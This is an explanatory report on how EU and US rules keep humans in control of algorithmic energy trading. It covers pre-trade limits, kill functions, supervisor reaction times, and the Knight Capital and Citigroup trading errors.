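# Human oversight of automated energy trading and the limits of slowing it down

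## How energy is traded and where computers decide

In wholesale energy markets, power producers, suppliers, large consumers and trading firms buy and sell electricity and natural gas before it reaches households and businesses. In Europe, trades range from contracts for delivery several years ahead to deals made five minutes before the power flows. Computers now do much of the trading closest to delivery. Trading programs use weather forecasts, plant data and prices to send, change and cancel orders without waiting for a person. Exchanges and grid operators run other programs that compute prices and send power plants instructions on how much to produce.

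Human oversight means the arrangements that let people approve, watch or stop what the programs do, or punish it afterwards. Regulators and exchanges have adopted several rules that work by slowing trading down. Whether the delay lets anyone make a decision depends on how much time each market leaves and on what happens to the physical power system in the meantime.

ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), a bulletin from the EU agency for the cooperation of energy regulators, explains how algorithmic trading is defined under REMIT, the EU regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. The definition covers trading in which a computer algorithm determines whether to send an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it after submission, with limited or no human intervention. It excludes software that only routes orders to an exchange or confirms trades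 already made.

### One megawatt-hour and its markets

Suppose a supplier expects its customers in Germany to use one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity between 18:00 and 19:00 on a winter weekday.

The supplier may begin months earlier by buying a future, a contract that fixes a price today for delivery over a later week, month, quarter or year. Its traders have hours or days to decide and can discuss the purchase with colleagues. S&P Global Commodity Insights' *Power markets boost algorithmic trading amid changing sector dynamics* (2023) reported that forward power trading was still done by humans, who mostly kept office hours, although the technology to automate it already existed. In gas, however, algorithms dominate trading for next-month delivery at the Dutch Title Transfer Facility (TTF), whose price is the European benchmark, according to *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets*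 (2024), a market study by the Dutch energy regulator ACM.

The day-ahead auction takes place the day before delivery. The supplier bids for the energy it will need in each period of the next day, and a wind farm offers what its forecast says it will produce. Both must submit by a fixed deadline, so a person can read every bid before it goes in. After the deadline, an optimisation program computes a price for each period from all the bids and the transmission capacity between countries.

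Forecasts change overnight, and the intraday market lets firms correct their positions. It opens at 15:00 on the day before delivery, according to *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026; BESS stands for battery energy storage systems). Firms can trade hours, half-hours and quarter-hours separately, which makes 24 + 48 + 96 = 168 products a day. In Germany, they can trade across the whole country until 30 minutes before delivery, and within a control area, the part of the network that one grid operator manages, until five minutes before. Three intraday auctions have supplemented this continuous trading since June 2024, but between auctions anyone can trade at any time of day or night, and a program can react to news within milliseconds.

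The grid operator then takes over, because some plants will produce less than they sold and some customers will use more than their supplier bought. Automatic controllers call on reserve plants and batteries within seconds, and control-room staff direct larger adjustments over the following minutes. These instructions on how much to produce or consume are called dispatch. In many US markets, the operator's optimisation software chooses which plants run and sets the price in one calculation, repeated every few minutes, and staff can override the result.

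This sequence involves two kinds of automation. Firms use their own trading algorithms, each serving one company's profit or its need for a balanced position. Competitors cannot see how these algorithms work, and many may act on the same market at once. The market or grid operator runs the optimisation that clears the day-ahead auction or dispatches plants, with one program handling everyone's bids at set times under common rules. A faulty trading algorithm first loses its owner money and disturbs other firms through prices, while a fault in the operator's program affects every participant directly.

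The intraday market is the fastest of these markets and also the smallest. Participants reported 783 terawatt-hours of intraday electricity trades in 2025, compared with 3,059 in day-ahead markets and 33,988 in forward markets, according to ACER figures that add purchases and sales together. Intraday trading therefore makes up about 2% of the total, although some double counting inflates the forward figure. It matters because it is the last market where firms can correct their own mistakes.

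### A battery revises its orders

The megawatt-hour for 18:00 may come from a battery. Suppose a battery that can charge or discharge at 29 megawatts (MW) for an hour is empty at 10:30. Its program plans to charge it between 13:00 and 14:00 and discharge it between 18:00 and 19:00. It has two orders waiting on the exchange, one to buy 29 MW for the afternoon hour at no more than €34 per MWh and one to sell 29 MW for the evening hour at no less than €80 per MWh.

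Both orders are waiting in order books. An order book lists the unfilled buy and sell orders for one product, and the exchange matches them continuously as new orders arrive. The cheapest seller for the afternoon hour asks €37, and nobody has yet offered €80 for the evening, so neither order has been matched.

At 10:31 a new forecast shows less wind in the evening. Wind farm owners who sold that output in the day-ahead auction must now buy it back, and their programs start to bid. The battery's program cancels its €80 offer, which is now too cheap, and recalculates. Evening power is now worth around €90, so it makes sense to pay more in the afternoon. The program therefore also withdraws the €34 order and sends a new one to buy 29 MW at up to €50. The exchange fills this from the cheapest sellers upwards.

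| Price asked for 13:00–14:00 | On offer before | Battery buys | Left in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| €37 | 22 MW | 22 MW | none |
| €45 | 12 MW | 7 MW | 5 MW |

The battery's operator pays each seller's own price, so the total is 22 × €37 + 7 × €45 = €1,129, or just under €39 per MWh. The €50 was the maximum price the operator would accept. The cheapest power left for other buyers in that hour now costs €45 per MWh.

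In the evening book, suppose buyers are by now waiting with 20 MW at €92 and 15 MW at €88. The battery sells 20 MW to the first group and 9 MW to the second, for €2,632, and earns €1,503 before energy losses, wear and fees. Had a wind farm's buy order reached the exchange before the cancellation, it would have matched the old offer at €80 and the battery would have received €312 less. That difference is why firms pay for speed. (The afternoon match uses the quantities and prices of a worked example in Hirsch and colleagues; the forecast and the evening prices are invented.)

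An order of this size moves the price because intraday books are thin. In *Simulating and analyzing a sparse order book*, Bergault and Cognéville (2024) studied 2021 data for Germany and France from EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges. Prices there can differ by as little as one cent, but there were wide gaps between the prices of waiting orders. Activity rose exponentially as delivery approached, so traders are busiest when they have the least time left to correct anything.

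Real battery programs repeat the calculation across all open products, at every market update or after a short fixed delay. The simplest version makes only combinations of trades that are profitable at current prices, so the battery can always physically carry out its schedule. Hirsch and colleagues added price forecasts, which let the program delay one half of a trade to seek a better price. In simulations on German order-book data for 2023 and 2024, this raised profits by up to 42%. It also let the program sell energy it had not yet bought.

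Two safeguards limit that risk. The program shrinks its forecast-based orders as the market's close approaches. It also compares each forecast-based plan with one that uses only current prices, and if the forecast-based plan's extra expected profit exceeds a threshold, it stops using forecasts for the rest of the session. A person chooses the threshold in advance, and both safeguards then run automatically.

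### How much of the trading is automated

ACER cannot yet count algorithmic trades directly, so the evidence on them is indirect. Firms will not start reporting a code for the algorithm behind a transaction until 29 October 2027.

According to the most quoted figures, automated systems accounted for 44% of the volume traded on EPEX in 2020 and 70% in 2024. ACER published these figures, citing the *Financial Times*. EPEX's own data for 2022, reported by S&P Global Commodity Insights, show that 59% of the volume in its continuous markets, and 83% of the orders, came through application programming interfaces, which connect software to the exchange. Helmut Spindler, who heads the trading platform PowerBot, cautioned that a person may still have created an order that arrives this way, and that other exchanges had much less automation. Spindler's own estimate for continuous intraday trading across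 Europe was about half of the volume. If the 44% and 70% figures also count everything that came through these interfaces, they overstate the share of trades in which no person took part, though automation has almost certainly increased.

ACER also reports that daily transactions in wholesale energy products rose from one million in 2015 to over 30 million in 2025. Most of these must be orders rather than completed trades. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2025) explains that orders on organised marketplaces make up more than 90% of the agency's records. Europe's coupled intraday market, which accounted for roughly 85% of all electricity trades on organised marketplaces, had 25 to 40 million completed trades a month in 2025. The 30 million also excludes a separate collection of intraday data. On its broadest count, ACER received about 54 million records a day in 2025 and more than 80 million by early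 2026.

The number of messages has grown much faster than the amount of energy traded. Between 2024 and 2025, records from continuous electricity trading rose by 76%, from 7.9 billion to 13.9 billion, while intraday volume rose by about 22%. The order-to-trade ratio, the number of order messages sent for each trade, has also risen. Programs that keep revising their orders would produce this pattern. Five participants generated 44% of all records in 2025, while half of all reporting participants submitted 28 or fewer.

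Firms' own declarations give a much lower figure. Of 21,169 registered market participants, only 671 have told regulators that they trade by algorithm. Most registered firms rarely trade, but 671 is still less than a quarter of the 2,812 that were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026. ACER contrasts this low number with what its surveillance analysts observe, and has reminded firms of their duty to declare.

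### What traders told the Dutch regulator

To find out why firms automate, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) interviewed twelve traders, trading platforms and technology providers, then surveyed a larger group of firms active in gas and electricity for delivery within 48 hours. About 20% of those surveyed replied. ACM analysed no trading data and did not check whether firms followed the procedures they described, so the study is best read as a record of what the industry says about itself.

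Firms most often named automation and efficiency as their reasons for using trading algorithms. A shift trader cannot attend to 168 products at once, and the quantities to be traded keep changing with renewable generation. A small cloud can alter a solar farm's output, and each new forecast may require trades in many quarter-hours. Respondents also mentioned getting more value from plants and batteries, managing risk, and splitting large orders into small ones that move the price less. Firms also face competition from traders without physical assets, who trade around 50% of intraday power volume by one platform's estimate. Firms that stayed with manual trading cited the cost of IT and expertise, or saw no need to automate.

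The programs differ in how much they decide. An execution algorithm carries out a decision someone has already made, for example to buy 50 MWh over the next two hours below a given price. A signal generator only recommends a trade. A trading algorithm combines the two and decides itself whether to trade. Firms in the power market used all three to about the same extent. Most algorithms still followed rules whose parameters traders set themselves, and self-learning systems were arriving slowly, according to ACM's *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*, the regulator's summary of the study.

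Of 19 respondents, 17 expected algorithms to make it easier to find a counterparty, and 13 expected prices to reflect new information more efficiently. Seven saw a risk of higher volatility, six saw a higher risk of manipulation, intended or not, and four thought algorithms tended to amplify price movements. Most respondents probably used algorithms, because 15 firms completed the questions meant for users and developers. Their optimism is some evidence of how algorithms affect the market, but it is also what one would expect from people who have invested in the technology.

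The complaints about manual trading are more specific. Interviewees recalled typical intraday trades of 100 MWh, but many trades are now a tiny fraction of 1 MWh. When a person posts a competitive price, an algorithm posts a slightly better one within milliseconds. To buy a large quantity, that person may have to accept every offer in the order book, at rising prices.

ACM also describes how two algorithms can unintentionally disturb a market. Algorithms A and B are each set to offer the lowest selling price, and they undercut each other until A goes below the lowest price B may accept. B then raises its price to just under the next-cheapest order in the book, and A follows, raising its price to just under B's. B can now undercut A again, and the cycle repeats. With thousands of changes a minute, other traders may no longer be able to read the order book. Some interviewees acknowledged such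 loops, but said that limits on price changes contain them.

### In the loop and on the loop

Designers of automated systems distinguish two roles for a human. A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. The stages of the example divide as follows.

| Stage | Time for a decision | What decides | Position of the human |
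|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys a power future | Hours to days | A trader | In the loop |
| Supplier and wind farm bid day-ahead | Hours, up to the deadline | Trading desk, often with software's help | In the loop, if a person releases the bids |
| Auction sets the day-ahead price | From the deadline until results are due | The market operator's optimisation | On the loop |
| Battery revises its intraday orders | Milliseconds | The firm's trading algorithm | On the loop |
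| Grid operator calls on reserves | Seconds to minutes | Automatic controllers, then control-room staff | On the loop for the controllers, in the loop for manual instructions |

The battery could not compete in the market if a human had to approve each action. By the time a trader had read and approved a proposed cancellation, another program would have bought the power at €80. ACER (2026) describes algorithmic trading as often running "at speeds and volumes beyond human capacity", which is accurate for single intraday orders.

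Practice is more mixed than the two terms suggest. At one firm in ACM's study, a signal generator proposes a trade and two people verify its parameters, which is a human in the loop. At another, the algorithm trades freely until it reaches a preset limit, then waits for the trader to click to continue or stop. Of the fifteen firms using or developing algorithms, fourteen had a kill function, which stops all algorithmic trading at once, and twelve required a trader to monitor the orders at all times. One firm trades by algorithm only in office hours for this reason. Another leaves its algorithms running overnight, monitored by a program that checks prices against an estimated fair value. It is doubtful whether "on the loop" still describes the arrangement when a program does the monitoring.

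### Delivery continues when trading stops

Electricity supply and demand must balance at every moment. The European grid has too little storage to absorb a large mismatch, and an uncorrected one endangers the stability of the whole system. Electricity is still produced and used when trading stops, whereas suspended shares stay with their owners until trading resumes. If a power exchange stops at 17:20, customers still switch on their ovens at 18:00 and wind farms still produce whatever the wind allows.

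Suppose the battery's program had sold the evening energy first, and trading halted before it bought the afternoon energy. The battery's owner would owe 29 MWh with nothing stored. If the market reopened in time, the program could still buy the energy, perhaps at a worse price. If not, the grid operator would have to find the 29 MWh elsewhere and charge the owner for the shortfall. When trading halts close to delivery, the grid operator's control room has to make the remaining corrections, in less time than the traders had.

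Gas allows somewhat more flexibility than electricity. ACM notes that the gas network tolerates a limited imbalance during the day, but that firms must balance their positions by the end of the day.

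## What the law requires of firms that trade by algorithm

EU law makes each firm responsible for controlling its own algorithms, and the rules depend on what the firm trades. Gas and power futures traded on an exchange fall under MiFID II, the EU directive on financial markets. Physical electricity, such as the evening hour sold from the battery, falls under REMIT, which had no rules specific to algorithms until 2024.

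The MiFID II rules are much more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (for regulatory technical standard), sets them out and has applied since 3 January 2018. The European Commission wrote it for investment firms, but its duties also cover some exchange members that don't need an investment firm licence, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator. An energy company that trades futures directly on an exchange can therefore face the same requirements as a specialist trading house.

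### Testing and approval

A firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market, in a system used only for testing and development. It must make sure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets and that staff can switch it off. It must also test the connection to the exchange, to check that the algorithm processes the exchange's data correctly and that its orders interact with the matching system as intended. Once a year, the firm must also run its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

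A person designated by senior management must authorise the algorithm's deployment. This approval covers the algorithm as a whole, so a program authorised on Monday morning can send thousands of orders by the evening without any further approval. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of products the algorithm trades, the number of exchanges it trades on, the prices and values of its orders, and the size of the position it may build up.

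Any substantial update needs a new authorisation. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they change the rules for setting prices, move to a new exchange, switch to another data feed or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

These testing and approval duties apply only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. Algorithms that only generate trading signals are exempt if a person carries out the trades by hand.

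### Limits on orders

Once the algorithm is live, every order passes through pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block it before it reaches the market. RTS 6 requires limits on each order's price, total value and volume, and on the number of messages the firm sends.

Suppose a firm trading power futures sets a maximum order volume of 50 MW. If a fault turns an order for 29 MW into one for 290 MW, the firm's system blocks it even if nobody notices the mistake. But many execution algorithms split large orders into smaller ones. Ten orders of 29 MW would each pass the check and still add up to 290 MW. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the limits to the original order and to each piece, and to check the running total.

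People set these limits in advance, and the controls then block orders without human involvement. A firm that still wants to send a blocked order may do so in exceptional cases, for a specific trade, after its risk management staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory. These are limits that traders cannot override on their own. It also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. ESMA thinks a soft block works best if the trader has to do something to dismiss it, such as re-entering the order details. A trader who only has to click a warning away may soon do so without reading it.

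Another control stops an algorithm that keeps repeating itself. The firm must count how many times a strategy has run, and the system must automatically disable the strategy after a preset number of repeated executions. The strategy stays off until a designated employee re-enables it.

For example, a strategy might buy 5 MW of a power future whenever the price falls below €40, with a limit of 20 repeats. If a fault prevents the program from registering its own purchases, it keeps buying until it reaches the limit at 100 MW. The employee can then investigate while the strategy sends no more orders. Few other controls in RTS 6 make a running algorithm wait for a human decision.

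The usefulness of this control depends on the limit the firm chooses. With a limit of 2,000 repeats, the same strategy could buy 10,000 MW before needing anyone's approval. RTS 6 sets no maximum and does not list any checks the employee must make before restarting the strategy. ESMA also accepts that the control does not suit every strategy, and lets firms leave it out if they justify this in their annual self-assessment.

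### Watching and stopping the algorithm

While an algorithm is sending orders, the trader in charge and a risk-control function independent of the trader must both monitor it in real time. The head of the trading desk does not count as independent, according to ESMA. Nor does an IT department, which lacks the authority to challenge a trader. The exchange and the regulator must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

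The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Staff must then act "as soon as possible", which a recital to RTS 6 limits to what is reasonable in terms of efficiency and expense. The law therefore puts a human on the loop but sets no fixed time limit for the human's response. A program that revises an order every tenth of a second could send 50 messages before the alert was due, and the trader would then still have to find out what was wrong.

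The Dutch firm that left a program to watch its algorithms overnight probably could not do so if it traded futures, because RTS 6 requires the trader and the risk staff to monitor them.

A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, on every exchange where it trades, if monitoring reveals a serious fault. To stop one algorithm without stopping the others, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does, which puts a human on the loop.

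Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. A battery operator whose program had already sold 29 MWh would still owe that energy after cancelling its remaining orders. RTS 6 partly addresses this problem by requiring firms to have a plan for managing their open orders and positions by other means, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market. For physical power, the plan would have to include someone who can buy the missing energy before trading closes.

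### Checks and records after the trade

After a trade, the firm must compare its own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, and be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time. It must also use automated surveillance to check its orders and trades for signs of manipulation. The surveillance system can issue alerts as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process involves manual work.

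For every material change to its trading software, the firm also records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency traders, which send very large numbers of orders at great speed, must record each order immediately and keep the record for five years. Each record includes a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. These records help investigators find out who was responsible, but they come too late to stop the trade.

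### A shorter rule for physical power and gas

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) revised REMIT and added Article 5a, which applies the same model to wholesale energy. Firms that trade by algorithm must have systems and risk controls suited to their business. Business Review's *REMIT II in the light of increasing investigations on market manipulation* summarises the aims, which are to make trading systems resilient, give them enough capacity, keep them within appropriate thresholds and limits, and prevent erroneous orders that could disrupt the market. Firms must also test and monitor their systems and prepare for failures.

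Article 5a covers all this in a few sentences and leaves most of the detail in RTS 6 open.

| Control | RTS 6, for energy derivatives | Article 5a, for physical power and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A designated person authorises each deployment and substantial update | No named approver |
| Stress tests | Twice the six-month peak in messages and trades | Testing required, with no set level |
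| Pre-trade limits | Price, value, volume and number of messages | "Appropriate" thresholds and limits |
| Repeated executions | Automatic stop until a designated employee restarts the system | No specific rule |
| Live monitoring | Trader and independent risk staff, with alerts within five seconds | Monitoring required, with no staffing rule or deadline |
| Emergency stop | Immediate cancellation of any or all unfilled orders | No explicit kill function |

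One argument for the looser wording is that firms in energy markets range from large trading houses to the owner of a single battery, and a small owner may not be able to afford an independent risk function. But this wording gives regulators no fixed standard to apply. If a firm's alert arrives after a minute, a regulator can prove a breach of RTS 6 from the delay alone, but under Article 5a it has to argue that a minute was too long for that business.

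Guidance from the Nordic power exchange Nord Pool fills part of the gap. Its best-practice guide has had a chapter on algorithmic trading since 2020. The third edition, *REMIT Best Practice Report* (2026), covers the revised regulation and adds a section on erroneous orders.

The new duties may also miss errors by human traders. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* notes that all erroneous-order cases under REMIT had until then appeared to involve human traders, but Article 5a does not apply to a firm that trades only by hand.

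### When a human takes trading out of the rules

Under REMIT, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011* (2011), trading counts as algorithmic only if it involves "limited human intervention or no such intervention at all". MiFID II uses nearly the same words. A firm might therefore hope to escape the rules by having a trader approve each order.

Under MiFID II, ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a computer has determined the price, quantity or timing of an order, even when a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. Only trading in which a person determines every parameter falls outside the definition. Requiring a trader's approval therefore adds a safeguard but does not exempt a firm from the other safeguards required for algorithmic trading.

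For energy, ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) gives examples of what firms must declare. They include programs a firm has built itself and any algorithm bought from a vendor, however simple. They also include trading platform tools that manage an order automatically, for instance by splitting it up or sending the unfilled part to another exchange.

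ACER does not count signal generators as algorithmic trading, because a human still has to check the suggested trade and act on it. It also excludes standard order types such as the iceberg order, which shows the market only part of a larger quantity, as long as the portions are fixed in advance and do not change with market conditions.

A program that prepares a complete order and waits for a click falls between these examples. ACER stresses in its letter that an algorithm in scope depends little or not at all on human intervention, which suggests that such a program might be exempt. ESMA's reasoning about almost identical wording suggests the opposite. The letter gives only ACER's view, so a firm that uses such a program would be safer declaring it.

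Since 7 May 2024, firms that trade by algorithm have had to notify ACER and the regulator in the country where they are registered. Most can do both through ACER's registration system, but firms in Italy, Romania and Slovenia notify their national regulator directly. A firm that lets others trade on an exchange under its own trading code must declare that as well.

The national regulator can ask a firm to describe its strategies, trading limits, tests and main risk controls, either regularly or when needed. Firms must keep records that allow the regulator to check compliance. However, the regulator does not approve algorithms before they trade.

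### The United States leaves it to the exchanges

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), considered detailed rules for trading firms but dropped them. Its debate covered futures markets in general, including gas and power futures, but not the physical electricity markets, which the energy regulator FERC oversees.

In December 2015, the CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required risk controls at the trading firm, the broker handling its futures business and the exchange. Certain automated traders would have had to register with the CFTC even if they held no customers' money. They would also have had to produce their source code on request, without a subpoena.

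The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) reports that the proposal drew 54 comment letters, with objections to the registration duty, the access to source code and the three layers of controls. Another 19 letters, all expressing concern, followed a public meeting in June 2016. A revised version that November reduced the three layers to two and changed the source-code provisions, but commenters still found it too prescriptive and too expensive for its benefits.

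In June 2020, CFTC commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT and 4–1 to propose three general principles for exchanges instead, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) by FIA, a futures industry association. The CFTC later adopted the principles. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. They can choose any reasonable controls.

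Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that Regulation AT was wrongly based on the assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. The rule would also have fixed in place a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although trading volumes had since grown by more than half. He thought exchanges understood the risks of their own systems better than the regulator did and needed the freedom to adapt. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called Regulation AT's provision for access to source code a "likely unconstitutional" overreach. He also thought that exchanges and firms already had good reasons to prevent errors, and that the new principles merely codified what exchanges were doing.

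Commissioner Rostin Behnam agreed that the principles asked for nothing new, and opposed them for that reason. The principles took up three sentences and left terms such as "market disruption" undefined, so exchanges could not know what the CFTC might later demand. Behnam also argued that objections to a few parts of Regulation AT did not justify discarding the rest. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz voted to propose the principles but against withdrawing Regulation AT. He wrote that parts of Regulation AT might have gone too far, but that its work on identifying risks and controls was still valuable.

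Behnam's main example was from autumn 2019, when the data generated by trading in Eurodollar futures, a contract on interest rates, reportedly increased tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and disconnected repeat offenders. Behnam thought mandatory message limits could have prevented the surge. The case partly supports both sides, because the exchange acted without detailed federal rules, as Tarbert and Quintenz would have expected, but only after the messages had multiplied.

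For human control, the important difference from the EU is that the US principles apply to exchanges rather than trading firms. They do not require a trading firm to name a person who approves an algorithm or restarts it after a fault, though an exchange may require this of its members. Regulation AT went further than Article 5a in one respect, because access to the code is much more intrusive than a European energy regulator's right to a description of a strategy.

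### What inspectors found

Two recent reviews of how firms apply RTS 6 covered financial trading firms, so they provide little direct evidence about firms that trade only physical power or gas.

The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, examined ten firms of various sizes that trade with their own money in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It read their self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

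All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them in their own gateway, which blocked any order that breached a limit. Firms also introduced algorithms through small, closely monitored pilot trades. Most kept a complete inventory of their algorithms.

The weaknesses were mainly in human oversight. In some firms, compliance staff understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge the traders effectively. Some inventories of algorithms did not state who was allowed to operate them, and some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for pre-trade controls. Where a few employees handled a large volume of market-abuse alerts, they were under considerable pressure.

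Testing also varied. Some firms simulated only a narrow range of market conditions, and those using third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. Some of these firms had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed the software, although RTS 6 makes a firm fully responsible for any trading software it buys. This is relevant to energy, where firms also trade with vendors' programs.

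The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. It also required two of them to give formal assurances of progress, known as attestations, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). As of September 2025, it had sent the firms no further data requests.

In the EU, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but ESMA found that practice often differed between firms and was "not always robust". In a 2026 briefing that responds to these findings, ESMA expects firms, among other things, to count how often each control is triggered and to use the figures when they revise their limits. A limit that has never blocked an order may be well chosen, or it may be too loose to stop a serious error.

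Neither regulator published figures on how quickly staff responded to alerts or how often anyone used a kill function. The reviews are therefore better evidence that firms have the required controls than that people can use them in time. The evidence is weaker still for physical energy, because ACM did not test the kill functions that Dutch firms reported.

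## How much a human supervisor can do in time

A supervisor can respond to a faulty trading algorithm only after the firm's monitoring system detects the problem. The supervisor must then notice the alert, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and act. The algorithm keeps trading throughout, so the damage depends on the total delay and on how fast it trades.

### Adding up the delays

RTS 6 allows the monitoring system up to five seconds to raise an alert. The rest of the delay comes from the human supervisor. Someone who is waiting for a signal and already knows the right response can press a button in well under a second, but working out what has happened takes much longer.

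Research on self-driving cars has measured how quickly people can take over from automation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These drivers could see the road and knew what the request meant. A trader who gets an alert must first find out which program is responsible and whether it is faulty, since a sudden burst of trading may be a correct reaction to news. Thirty seconds is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long a trader needs to take over.

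Suppose a fault makes the battery's program repeatedly sell power for 18:00–19:00. It sends ten orders a second, each for 1 MW, and buyers accept all of them. The alert appears after five seconds. The trader takes another thirty seconds to notice it, understand it and use the kill function, which works at once.

| Time since the fault began | Event | Sold with no position limit | Sold with a limit of 29 MW |
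|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds | Sales reach the battery's capacity | 29 MW | 29 MW |
| 5 seconds | Alert appears | 50 MW | 29 MW |
| 35 seconds | Trader stops the program | 350 MW | 29 MW |

The battery can deliver only 29 MWh in that hour, so without a limit its owner has sold 321 MWh too much. If the trader buys the excess back at €20 per MWh more than the sale price, the mistake costs €6,420. It would probably cost more, because such a large purchase would push up the price in a thin order book. With the limit, the system blocks the thirtieth order before the alert appears.

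A program that sends r orders a second, each for q megawatts, trades r × q × T megawatts in T seconds. If the firm has a position limit L, its exposure is the smaller of r × q × T and L. The trader's speed affects the result only if T is shorter than L ÷ (r × q), which here is 2.9 seconds. A trader who needed 15 seconds instead of 30 would reduce the uncapped sales from 350 MW to 200 MW but make no difference to the capped ones, so errors this fast need an automatic limit. If the program sent only one order every ten seconds, it would take almost five minutes to reach the limit, and the trader would stop it after three or four orders.

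The limit must count unfilled orders as well as completed trades. Otherwise, if the exchange's confirmations arrived one second late, another ten orders would get through. It should block only orders that increase the position, so that the trader can still buy the energy back.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of searching

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what went wrong.

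Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused the function's software switch for the new code, so orders for the new programme activated the old function on this server. The function had originally stopped trading when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders without checking how many shares it had already traded, and it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

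Knight's staff had several chances to see the problem. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to customer orders. But their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one had come from.

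Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technology team looked for the cause while trading continued. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses without anyone needing to understand the fault.

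The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block an order. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. These positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. A limit that blocked orders at $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second, and even a $200 million limit would have stopped it in under 90 seconds.

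The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access, and fined it $12 million. Knight could at least resell the shares, although at a loss. An electricity trader whose system had the same fault just before delivery might have no time to reverse the trades.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A price feed was unavailable, so the system had used −1 as the index price, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader thought this looked right and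 continued.

A window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at one per second would have taken almost twelve minutes. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft block with one click, and chose to override. Hard blocks still removed $248 billion from the basket by stopping 58 orders that each exceeded a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

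The trading system rejected seven more orders. An algorithm then began selling the remaining $189 billion in small portions that it would spread over the day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 08:56:46 | The system has raised 284 alerts about large orders |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position on a risk screen |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the remaining orders |
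| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the desk in charge of monitoring |

The system flagged the orders within six seconds, but the trader did not notice the position for more than ten minutes. The team that normally monitored such orders had handed the task to another desk at 08:48 because of planned leave. That desk mainly watched orders from outside clients and did not escalate the alerts. When the market fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The software used by a second monitoring team had filtered out all but eight of the 284 alerts. That team's email arrived twenty minutes after the cancellation, and when nobody replied, the team waited four hours before following up.

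After noticing the position, the trader took three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the orders. Citigroup sold an average of $1.7 million of shares a second, so it sold roughly $350 million of the $1.4 billion total during that time.

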